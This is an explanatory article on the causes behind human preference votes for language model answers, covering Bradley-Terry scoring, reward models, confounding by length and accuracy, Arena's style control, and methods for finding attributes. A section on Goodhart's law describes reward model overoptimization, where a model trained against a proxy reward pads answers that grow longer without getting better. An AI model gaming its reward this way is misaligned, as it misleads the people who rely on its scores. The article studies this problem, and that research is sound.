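# What drives human preference labels for language model answers

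## What is a preference label, and what does it mean for an attribute to drive it?

A human preference label records which of two or more answers to the same prompt a person chose as the best. The answers come from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The prompt is whatever someone typed, such as a question, a request for a poem, or a piece of broken code. Companies and researchers collect very large numbers of these labels to rank models against each other and to train new models toward the kind of answer people choose.

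Winning answers tend to have properties in common. They may be longer than the losing ones, have more headings and lists, or sound more confident. People sometimes choose answers for these properties, but a property can also be more common in winning answers without causing them to win. An attribute is any property on which two answers can differ. It drives the label if changing it, while holding everything else fixed, changes the chance that people choose the answer.

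### How one label comes about

The best-known public source of labels is Arena, a website earlier called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types any prompt, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models, then presses one of four buttons: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, it's a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes that people cast after seeing the names do not count toward the rankings.

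A mark out of ten would carry more information than a comparison, but Chiang and colleagues reasoned that tens of thousands of strangers will never share a grading standard, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they like better. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) supports this reasoning with Arena votes on models that did not change between 2023 and 2024. In fourteen pairs of models that visitors judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet across all such pairs in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend. People had changed their idea of an acceptable answer but still mostly ranked two answers the same way.

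Labels for training usually come from paid workers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how a company writes detailed instructions, hires a data vendor, and receives labels in weekly batches; a smaller contract costs around $500,000 and might run for six weeks. The workers often mark how strongly they prefer one answer. An early interface at the AI company Anthropic offered eight steps, from strongly favouring A to strongly favouring B, with no option for a tie. Anthropic then discarded the strength ratings and used only which answer the worker preferred for training.

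The final record contains only a prompt, two answers and a choice between them. The label doesn't include a reason for the choice or establish that the chosen answer is correct. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

### From choices to scores

To get from a heap of such choices to a ranking, Arena uses a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a single number for its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

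P(A beats B) = 1/(1+exp(-(a-b)))

If a is 2.1 and b is 1.0, the gap is 1.1. Since exp(-1.1) is about 0.33, the formula gives 1/1.33, or about 0.75, so A should win about three comparisons in four. With no gap, the formula gives 0.5. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both strengths would change nothing.

The formula also predicts results for pairs that have never been compared. If B in turn is 1.1 stronger than C, then A is 2.2 stronger than C and should beat it 90% of the time. Lambert notes that real preferences may not be transitive, meaning that people could prefer A to B and B to C, yet prefer C to A. Chiang and colleagues can still calculate sound margins of error for the fitted strengths when the formula is only roughly true.

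Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes before a language model goes on the leaderboard, and the site usually collects more than that first.

Developers use the same formula to train a reward model, which is a language model adapted to read a prompt and an answer and output a single number, the reward. The rewards of the two answers serve as a and b. For each labelled pair, the error is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the chosen answer. The error is 0.29 if the chosen answer's reward is 1.1 higher than the rejected answer's, and 1.39 if it is 1.1 lower. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters until the average error over the dataset is small. Developers then have a language model write answers, score them with the reward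 model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This step gives reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) its name.

A leaderboard assigns a strength to each competitor, and the fitting procedure doesn't use the text of the answers. A reward model instead estimates the strength of each answer from its text, so anything in the text that helps predict the winner, including the number of words, can affect the reward.

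The two uses also overlap. LMArena has told visitors that their preferences have already changed how companies train models and which models they release, and Arena shares conversations with the companies whose unreleased models it tests. Labels from language models now replace human labels in much of this work, though Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

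### Four claims about one attribute

One claim about correlation is that answers with a confident tone beat hedged ones more often than not. A log of votes is enough to check it.

A stronger claim is that tone drives the votes, meaning that more people would pick a hedged answer if it were rewritten in a confident tone with the same content. Testing this claim with a log of votes requires further assumptions, because confident answers may differ from hedged ones in many other ways.

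A stated reason is an attribute, such as tone, that a voter mentions when asked about a choice they have made. It differs from a stated priority, which is something people say they care about in answers generally, with no particular choice in front of them. People can be wrong about what influenced their choice, so a voter swayed by tone may sincerely report having picked the more accurate answer.

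Finally, votes can't show whether confidence makes the answer better, no matter how many we collect, unless we assume that people vote for the better answer. Without that assumption, we need an outside standard, such as checking the facts.

An attribute can drive the label without improving the answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a labeller may reward confidence in an answer that is wrong. A correct warning about a drug interaction makes a medical answer better even if every voter skims past it. An attribute can also drive the label without correlating with it. If people disliked length but preferred accuracy, and accurate answers tended to be longer, the two effects could cancel, and the longer answer would win half the time.

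The technical literature's use of the word "spurious" blurs the difference between what makes an answer good and what causes a labeller to prefer it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), for example, defines spurious factors as those that do not causally influence the "true reward", and gives length and stylistic bias as examples. This definition is about the quality of the answer and leaves open whether length or style influences the labeller. If a labeller picks an answer for its bullet points, the bullet points caused the label, and a reward model that gives credit for bullet points has learned something true about that labeller. The objection to the model has to be that the labeller's choice was a poor measure of quality.

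Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, borrow the distinction between a construct, which is what researchers want to know about, and an indicator, which is what they record. The label is an indicator, and they argue that it works as a measure of preference only if annotators have a shared understanding of what they are judging, stable views, and an interface that doesn't distort those views. Even the first condition is doubtful, because one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Even if each is consistent, the pooled labels will mix three different measurements. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many labelling tasks, especially those where one answer is clearly better, probably meet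 the conditions well enough. The problem is worst where the judgment is about values or the criteria are vague.

### The choice that nobody made

An attribute of an answer caused a person's choice if the person would have chosen differently without it. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a shirt and picks answer A, which sets out the steps as a numbered list. The causal effect of the list is the difference between this choice and the one the same person would have made if answer A had given the same steps in an ordinary paragraph. If the person would have picked A anyway, the list had no effect on that choice, however much the person likes lists.

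Only one of the two choices ever happens. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) build a formal causal model of preference data on this comparison and call the missing choice the fundamental challenge of causal inference. Researchers therefore estimate an average effect instead. Suppose that 62 of 100 people pick A when it has the list, and that 55 of the same 100 would have picked it as a paragraph. The average effect of the list is then 7 percentage points. The average would be the same whether the list led 7 people to switch to A and none to switch away, or 10 to switch to A and 3 to switch away.

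Comparing answers that happen to have lists with answers that don't can mislead because of confounders. A confounder affects both the attribute and the choice, so the two go together without one causing the other. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, get answers full of dense jargon, and also like detailed, technical answers. Lay users ask simpler questions and see less jargon. Pooling all the votes makes jargon look popular, even though lay users might well reject the same jargon if they saw it. Expertise is the confounder here, because it affects both which answers voters see and which they choose. This problem can arise whenever the people who write the prompts also judge the answers, as they do in Arena.

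A mediator is a step through which a cause works, and it is easy to mistake for a confounder. Suppose a developer instructs a model to write longer answers. The model uses the extra room to add a worked example, and people choose the new answers because of the example. The instruction caused those wins through the example, so the example is the mediator.

A slightly different question is whether people respond to word count itself. For this question, content is a confounder, because a fuller answer's content makes it both longer and more likely to win. A researcher who compares only answers with equal content will correctly find that word count does little. But that comparison would give the developer the wrong advice, because the instruction worked by adding content. The right comparison depends on what one wants to know, so it can't be determined from the votes.

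### Length and accuracy in 1,000 pairs

An invented example shows how far a correlation can mislead. It has 1,000 pairs of answers, each with a longer and a shorter one. The longer answer is more accurate in 600 pairs, because getting things right often takes more words. It is less accurate in 200 pairs and equally accurate in the other 200. The people judging the answers ignore length. They pick the more accurate answer 75% of the time when there is one, and choose at random otherwise.

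| Compared with the shorter answer, the longer one is | Pairs | Longer answer's chance of winning | Wins for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| more accurate | 600 | 75% | 450 |
| less accurate | 200 | 25% | 50 |
| equally accurate | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |

The longer answer wins 60% of 1,000 votes cast by people who do not care about length. That is too far from 50% to be luck, since the margin of error is about three percentage points either way.

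The effect of length disappears when the pairs are split by accuracy. When the two answers are equally accurate, the longer one wins exactly half the time. When they differ in accuracy, the more accurate one wins 75% of the time, whether it is longer or shorter. A Bradley-Terry regression gives the same result. With length as the only attribute, being longer appears to add 0.41 points of strength, the gap that produces a 60% win rate. When the regression also includes accuracy, being more accurate adds 1.10 points and being longer adds nothing. Arena's "style control", which adjusts model scores for measured differences in style, extends the Bradley-Terry formula in a similar way.

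This was easy partly because there were enough pairs in which the longer answer was not the more accurate one. If the longer answer had been more accurate in all 1,000 pairs, it would have won 75% of them, and no analysis of the data could have separated the effects of length and accuracy. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar think attributes are often almost this strongly correlated; few answers, for example, are both complete and succinct.

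It also helps that somebody had measured the answers' accuracy. The public Arena log that Chen and colleagues used gives the length of both answers in about 1.8 million comparisons, but none of the text. You can use that log to work out how often the longer answer wins, but not to split the pairs by which answer was right.

### What happens when a developer acts on the correlation

This doesn't necessarily matter if the only aim is to predict votes. In the invented example, the rule "the longer answer wins" correctly predicts 60% of votes on new pairs of the same kind. That is reasonable, since a rule based on perfect knowledge of accuracy would correctly predict only 70%.

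But developers use reward models to change what language models write. Suppose a developer sees that longer answers win 60% of comparisons and trains a model to pad its answers, leaving their accuracy unchanged. The developer expects the new model to win 60% of comparisons against the old one, but it wins 50%. If the padding also introduces mistakes, so that the longer answer is less accurate in 600 pairs and more accurate in only 200, the longer answer wins 40%. People judge answers as they did before, but the training has changed how length and accuracy are related.

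This is a version of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe nearly the same case in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and call it causal Goodhart. If informative answers are both longer and better, a reward model may rely on length, and selecting answers by its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

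They also measured how optimisation against a reward model goes wrong in general. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models. The large model's score for the answers rose at first and later fell. When they optimised by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest reward, the large model's score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's original ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimisation past that point lowers the score.

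The experiment doesn't show how much of that harm came from mistaking correlates for causes, but it does make random noise alone an unlikely explanation. Gao and colleagues show that if a reward model equalled the judge's score plus simple random error, optimizing for it would raise the judge's score by less than the reward model predicted, but the judge's score would never start to fall.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar come closer to isolating the causal problem. They took answers already scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and produced the labels from a formula that gave instruction-following three times the weight, so they knew what drove the labels. They trained reward models on sets of pairs in which the two attributes were more or less correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, a reward model picked the winner in 67.6% of new pairs of the same kind, and in 57.8% of pairs where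 the correlation ran the other way. With no correlation in training, the figures were 69.3% and 64.5%, so some of the drop would have occurred anyway, but the correlation roughly doubled it. Testing on familiar pairs would barely have revealed this. Both attributes did drive the labels, but the training data made it hard to tell how much each one counted. In the full dataset the answers came from, the correlation is 0.63.

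Results from simulated robot tasks hint that this matters in practice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 between a reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar pairs and the robot's later performance. The finding may not carry over to language models, and it comes from a paper proposing its own remedy, but it suggests testing reward models on pairs where the usual correlations no longer hold.

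Collecting more labels doesn't help if they come from the same kind of pairs. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways in which training picks up an attribute that doesn't affect quality. The attribute may predict the winner directly, or it may predict the winner indirectly because it correlates with something that does matter. Both depend on the kind of pairs in the dataset rather than the number. With a million more pairs like the 1,000 above, the longer answer would still win 60% of the time, with a smaller margin of error. Moya and colleagues instead add pairs of equal quality that differ only in the unwanted attribute, and pick the winner at random. For length, that would mean equally accurate answers of different lengths, with the longer one marked as the winner half the time.

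## Which attributes go with winning a comparison?

Two answers to the same prompt usually differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which differences explain a preference. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates this with a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, not a name near the start of the alphabet. A statistical model lacks this common sense and may attribute part of the choice to alphabetical order.

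Researchers look for the attributes that go with winning in two ways. They can choose attributes in advance, measure them in every answer, and fit a regression, which is a formula that predicts the winner from the measurements. Or they can have an algorithm find how the answers differ and then work out what each difference means, which can reveal attributes nobody thought to measure. Both methods find attributes that correlate with winning, but these may not be what drives people's choices.

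### Attributes named in advance

In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) studied 5,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries for which OpenAI had released human choices. The attributes they listed included length, fluency, the number of invented facts, and whether the summary served the same purpose as the post, such as asking for advice. They computed some attributes from the text and had GPT-4 judge the rest. To count invented facts, GPT-4 split each summary into single statements and checked each against the post. In a manual check of 50 summaries, GPT-4 had split 43 correctly.

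A Bradley-Terry model then ranked the attributes by treating them as competitors. When a summary won, each of its attributes scored a win over each attribute of the losing summary. Attributes that both summaries shared were not counted. Serving the same purpose as the post ranked first, followed by clarity, a matching style and fluency. Having no invented facts ranked only seventh, but having many ranked last. The fitted strengths imply that "same purpose" would beat "many invented facts" 92% of the time.

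The favoured attributes varied by task. People tended to prefer longer summaries of news articles, but for Reddit posts, being the longest summary ranked only eighth among favoured attributes. The attributes that went with losing varied less, and included being too short and containing invented facts.

This way of scoring credits every attribute of the winner, including any that didn't influence the choice. Suppose a fluent summary with no invented facts beats a short one with two invented facts. "Short" then counts as losing to both "fluent" and "no invented facts", even if the person only noticed the invented facts. Hu and colleagues found that many of their attributes were correlated. Short summaries covered less of the post, and fluent, clear ones tended to have fewer invented facts.

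A regression on several attributes at once handles this better, because it compares answers that are alike in the other measured attributes. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports one on PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries talked to 21 models and rated the answers from 1 to 100. A Google text classifier estimated how likely each answer was to show attributes such as compassion, reasoning or toxicity. Reasoning and nuance were so closely correlated that the researchers multiplied them into one measure. An answer scoring 1 on that measure had about 2.8 times the odds of getting the top rating (the chance of coming top divided by the chance of not coming top) as an answer scoring 0. For telling a personal story, the multiplier was about 0.64. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*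 (2026) also relates features of answers to PRISM ratings.

More toxic answers were more likely to win, though only in conversations about controversial subjects and not in the other two types. Yet toxic answers also got lower ratings on average. Kyrychenko and colleagues conclude that reducing ratings to a single winner may lose important details. The direction of an attribute's association can depend on whether the researcher asks which answer won or how much people liked it.

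### Finding attributes in the data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, start without a list. Their method has five stages.

First, they turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Subtracting the embedding of answer B from that of answer A gives a numerical record of how the two differ. The numbers contain useful information, but a reader can't interpret any one of them.

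Second, they train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. An autoencoder is a small network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then approximately reconstructs the input from them. Here each difference becomes 32 numbers, called features. "Sparse" means that only about four are nonzero for any pair, so each pair is described by a few recurring differences. A positive value means answer A has more of the feature, and a negative value means B does. Allowing 128 features made more of them redundant and did not improve predictions of the labels.

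Third, a language model describes each feature. It reads five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and names the difference they share, such as "uses emojis". Movva and colleagues generate five candidate descriptions this way.

Fourth, they check the descriptions. Another language model reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits the description better, without seeing the feature's value. The correlation between its marks and the feature's values is the description's fidelity. They keep the candidate description with the highest fidelity, and drop the feature if the correlation could easily be due to chance. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed. Mean fidelity was only 0.33, so a description can be informative but still miss much of what the feature responds to. Movva and colleagues advise reading the answer pairs before relying on a description.

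Human choices come in only at the fifth stage. For each feature, they fit

P(A wins) = 1/(1+exp(-(α + βz + γx)))

where z is the value of the feature, x is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. This is the formula for the Bradley-Terry model with measured differences in place of the gap in strength. If β is positive, the feature goes with winning among pairs with the same difference in length. Without x in the formula, features that mostly reflected length would appear to predict the winner.

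To make β easier to read, they convert it into a change in win rate, which is the predicted chance that an answer wins when it has more of the feature than its rival, minus the chance when it has less. If the two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a change of 19 points means an answer wins about 59.5% of the time when it has more of the feature and 40.5% when it has less.

### What went with winning

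Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, including Arena and PRISM. In Community Alignment, people chose among four answers that one model had written to reflect different values. HH-RLHF is an early Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and PKU-SafeRLHF concerns safety. A Reddit dataset contains pairs of comments and uses upvotes instead of votes between models. The last dataset is the mixture of preference data used to train the Tulu 3 model.

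| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Arena | avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | -14 |
| Arena | refuses the request | -31 |
| Community Alignment | answers directly with practical suggestions | +36 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | -34 |
| Community Alignment | uses prose instead of lists | -48 |
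| HH-RLHF | gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with violent or illegal requests | -14 |
| PRISM | has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | won't give opinions on controversial topics | -14 |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Direct, relevant answers and answers with structured formatting tended to win across datasets, but most of the other features were specific to one dataset. The table has no entries for accuracy because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. Correctness might have dominated the choices on those questions, and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. So we can't tell from the table whether formatting matters more than correctness.

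These results are also averages over people. In Community Alignment, using prose instead of lists was more strongly associated with losing than any other feature, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators preferred prose.

To see how much of the choice the features account for, they compared predictions from the features with those of a reward model trained on the full text. They scored both by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher chance of "A wins" to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that A lost. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Averaged over five of the datasets, the features scored 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The features nearly matched the reward model on Arena (0.700 against 0.716) but fell well short on HH-RLHF (0.587 against 0.789). The 32 features therefore missed most of what the reward model used to predict choices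 in HH-RLHF.

Some Community Alignment annotators also wrote down why they chose an answer. Movva and colleagues checked the features against 5,000 of these explanations by having a language model judge whether each one mentioned any of the four features active in the corresponding pair of answers. The model found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when it used four random inactive features.

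The gap is good evidence that the features describe differences people notice, but weaker evidence that they describe what influenced their choice. The active features are the ones on which the answers differ most, whether or not they predict the winner, so anyone who mentions a real difference is likely to produce a match. The judging model was also told to ignore direction, so someone who praised an answer for discussing AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI".

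### Preferences that the pairs can't reveal

The first four stages use no labels. Movva and colleagues call the features these stages produce measurable preferences, because people could have shown a preference on them. They call the ones that predict people's choices expressed preferences. If both answers in every pair were equally polite, politeness would never predict the winner, however much people cared about it.

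PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the attributes that go with winning depend on where the answers come from. Annotators in both datasets got the same instruction to start conversations about values. The PRISM answers came from 21 models and differed in style, tone, and whether the model engaged with subjects like abortion at all. The Community Alignment answers came from a single model and differed in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. None of the features that Movva and colleagues describe for Community Alignment is about refusing to answer, but these annotators may have seen hardly any refusals, so this doesn't show that they had no view on them.

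*DecipherPref* found that off-topic content made little difference to which news summaries people preferred. Hu and colleagues explain that the summaries rarely strayed from the subject of the article. A weak association can therefore mean either that people don't care about an attribute or that the answers barely differed in it. You can tell these apart by checking how often the attribute varied, which can be done before paying for any preference labels.

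### When the sign changes

Some attributes go with winning in one dataset but losing in another. Movva and colleagues applied the same twelve general descriptions to each dataset, having a language model mark which answer fitted each description better in 10,000 pairs per dataset. Flippant jokes went with winning on Reddit and in Arena but losing in HH-RLHF. An informal tone went with winning in Arena, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of the twelve.

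The datasets differ just as sharply on refusals. In Arena, the refusal feature was strongest when one model correctly refused a toxic request and the other complied, and visitors overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. In HH-RLHF, answers that complied with violent or illegal requests tended to lose, as the table shows. In PKU-SafeRLHF, complying with a harmful request lowered the win rate by 34 points.

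The people, prompts, instructions and available answers all differ between HH-RLHF and Arena, and any of these differences could reverse the sign. Part of HH-RLHF consists of prompts written to provoke harmful answers, where the less harmful answer was supposed to win. Arena visitors presumably want their requests fulfilled, and nobody has given them a safety guideline. The reversal alone therefore doesn't show that Arena attracts people with different values.

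Sustainability shows a similar problem within a single dataset. Answers that emphasised it did badly in Community Alignment, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves at the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that the emphasis was mostly irrelevant to the request. For example, someone who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event got advice about renting or buying second-hand. People may have rejected these answers for being off-topic, and would perhaps have welcomed the same advice if they had asked about the environment. Irrelevance is probably not the full explanation, because the strength of the association also varied with the annotators' politics.

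### What the regression leaves open

Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure their features causally affect people's choices. One reason is that the formula above contains only a single feature and the difference in length, so the 19 points for formatting include the effect of anything else that tends to come with formatting. When they put each dataset's ten strongest features into one regression, 47 of the 50 features across five datasets still predicted the winner, so most of them aren't just duplicates of each other. But that regression leaves out accuracy and which model wrote the answer. If better models also use more headings, some of the effect measured for headings comes from the better answers.

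They add that a model can learn a feature from the labels whether or not that feature caused the preferences. They tested this by swapping the winner and loser in the 1,000 Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then training a reward model on the altered data. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test of reward models where guessing would score 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. Developers can therefore use attributes that correlate with winning to predict what a reward model will learn.

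### Principles that reproduce the labels

A second method of discovery asks a language model for explanations instead of using embeddings. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process by starting from the judgments and looking for a short constitution that would reproduce them.

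A language model reads each pair along with the human choice and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". Many proposals are nearly the same, so the researchers group similar ones and keep one at random from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to every pair and records which answer the principle favours, or that it isn't relevant. The researchers discard principles that are rarely relevant or don't help to reproduce the labels, and rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones. The top few become the constitution. The researchers test it by having a language model use it to judge pairs, and the score is the share of human choices the model reproduces.

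Extracting principles from labels works when the labels follow a known rule. Findeis and colleagues created datasets with rules such as preferring cats to dogs, and often recovered principles close to the originals. They also reversed every label in a set of human judgments. With principles extracted from 65 reversed pairs, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs, compared with 27% without them. Principles extracted from the original labels did not improve agreement, because GPT-4o already agreed with people about as often without them. A high score on ordinary labels may therefore reflect the language model's own judgment more than the principles.

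They also tested individual principles on about 13,000 pairs. Choosing the "overly lengthy" answer matched 57.1% of the choices in Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, where it was relevant to nearly every pair. Choosing the answer with a numbered list matched a larger share, 62.3% and 71.6%, but was relevant to fewer than half the pairs in Arena and fewer than a fifth in PRISM. One preference again reversed between the datasets, with neutrality over information matching 58.0% of choices in PRISM but only 40.8% in Arena.

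None of this shows which principle people followed. In the invented example of 1,000 pairs, "choose the longer answer" would reproduce 60% of the labels, though none of the labelers cared about length. Two principles that pick the same winners also get the same score, whichever one people followed.

Findeis and colleagues call this the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for very different models that fit the same data equally well. In their own results for one set of human labels, three of six runs produced principles that favoured wordy or redundant answers, while one constitution for the same dataset included a principle favouring concise ones. They still think it is useful to know that a bad principle fits the labels, since a reward model trained on those labels may learn it too.

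Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking the top ten features or principles from each. When they put each method's ten into a regression with answer length, 43 of the 50 features predicted the winner, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles for Arena tended to be broad, such as answering "with creativity and clarity", and none mentioned Markdown formatting or the preference for unsafe answers. However, Movva and colleagues developed one of the two methods, and their result depends on which principles make the top ten. When Findeis and colleagues went through 400 candidate principles by hand, they found numbered lists mentioned among them. In a joint regression, each method added information that the other lacked, so researchers have reason to use both.

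Wojtowicz and colleagues add a step in which people can correct the system's inferences about their tastes. After someone makes a choice, the system displays its inferences, and the person can confirm or change them. In experiments with about 450 people each, on moral dilemmas and on films, these corrections improved predictions of later choices. When they applied the discovery stage to language model answers, the 15 dimensions it found captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with 14 to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines.

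### A dataset where longer answers didn't win

Length is the best-known correlate of winning, but at least one dataset doesn't show this correlation. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people compare answers to a broad mix of instructions. The chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. When GPT-3.5 judged instead, the answers it chose averaged 49.0 words and those it rejected averaged 50.2.

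Bansal and colleagues warn that this doesn't show people are indifferent to length in general. All the answers came from one small model, Alpaca-7B, with a low cap on length, so there may have been few pairs in which one answer was much longer. Equal averages could also hide opposite effects if people wanted more detail on some questions and less on others.

But because both answers in a pair came from Alpaca-7B, differences in model strength couldn't contribute to the correlation between length and winning. In Arena, the two answers usually come from different models. If the stronger models also write longer answers, longer answers will win more often even among voters who ignore length.

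## Can statistical adjustment separate style from substance?

A model can rank higher on a leaderboard because it gives better answers, because it writes longer and more heavily formatted ones, or both. Leaderboards try to use statistical adjustment to separate these causes. They measure the style of each answer, estimate how strongly style is associated with winning, and remove style's estimated contribution from each model's score.

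### Adding style to the ranking formula

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced Arena's version of this adjustment, style control, in August 2024. LMSYS was the research group that ran the site at the time, and it wanted to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude so low. It added four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1+exp(-(a - b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

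As before, a and b are the strengths of the two models. Each z is a difference between the two answers in length, headings, bold text or lists, and each γ is a weight. The regression estimates the weights and strengths together. If the two answers match in style, every z is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. The adjusted strengths are therefore estimates of which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

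LMSYS counts length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process. The length feature is

(length of A - length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. A 20-token gap gives a feature of 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. LMSYS then rescales each feature to have a standard deviation of 1, so that the weights are comparable.

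Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. At that weight, when two models are equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the weight for lists then included some of the effect of length. The weight for length may likewise include the effects of things that LMSYS didn't measure.

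Some models moved a long way in the overall ranking:

| Model | Rank without style control | Controlling length only | Controlling formatting only | Controlling both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first, and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

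### A lead of 64% becomes 57%

If model A beats model B in 64% of votes, its log-odds of winning (the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses) are ln(64/36), or 0.575. In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, this is the gap in strength between the two models.

A's answers typically have 400 tokens and B's have 200, so the length feature, which is the difference divided by the total, is 200/600, or 0.333. Suppose the regression gives length a weight of 0.9 (for simplicity, without rescaling the feature). Length then accounts for 0.9 × 0.333, or 0.30, of the log-odds. Subtracting this from A's original log-odds of 0.575 leaves 0.275. After adjustment, A should beat B with probability 1/(1+exp(-0.275)), or about 57% of the time. On Arena's scale, where 400 points stand for a tenfold difference in odds, A's lead shrinks from 100 points to 48.

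If A always wrote 400 tokens and B always wrote 200, their votes could not determine the length weight of 0.9, because a change in the two models' strengths could offset any change in the weight. The estimate has to come from variation within each model's answers, such as when A writes less than usual or B writes more. If A wins less often then, length gets a positive weight.

The weight for length is therefore a within-model effect. Style control gives each model's strength its own term in the formula, so strong models that happen to be wordy don't inflate the weight. But the adjustment then applies this weight to the typical difference in length between models, which makes sense only if extra length means the same thing between models as it does within one.

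### Padding or content?

The 57% may reflect a preference for longer answers regardless of content. If so, part of A's lead comes from length, and the adjusted score is a fairer measure of its quality.

A may instead use its extra 200 tokens for a worked example or a warning, and people may choose its answers for that content. If so, the 0.30 that the adjustment removes is part of A's quality, and A deserves its 64%.

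The existing votes fit both readings equally well, but the readings predict different results if B starts padding its answers to 400 tokens without adding content. A's share of the votes should fall to 57% on the first reading and stay at 64% on the second.

In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the regression that omitted accuracy attributed the effect of accuracy to length. Style control also has no term for accuracy, so it would lower the score of any model whose answers were longer because they were more accurate.

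LMSYS described its analysis as observational and warned of confounders it had not measured. For example, a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies the same method to the French site compar:IA and similarly warns that the adjusted strength "should not be read as pure skill".

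The adjustment can also remove too little, because the effect of any unmeasured style feature stays in the score. In April 2025 Arena tried adding two features to the adjustment: the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which a language model classified on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose, so the four original terms did not cover some differences in presentation.

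But tone can be part of an answer's substance. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers do so 54% of the time. Arena thinks the second result comes from people who ask the model to make fun of them. In those cases, adjusting for tone would penalise the model for following instructions.

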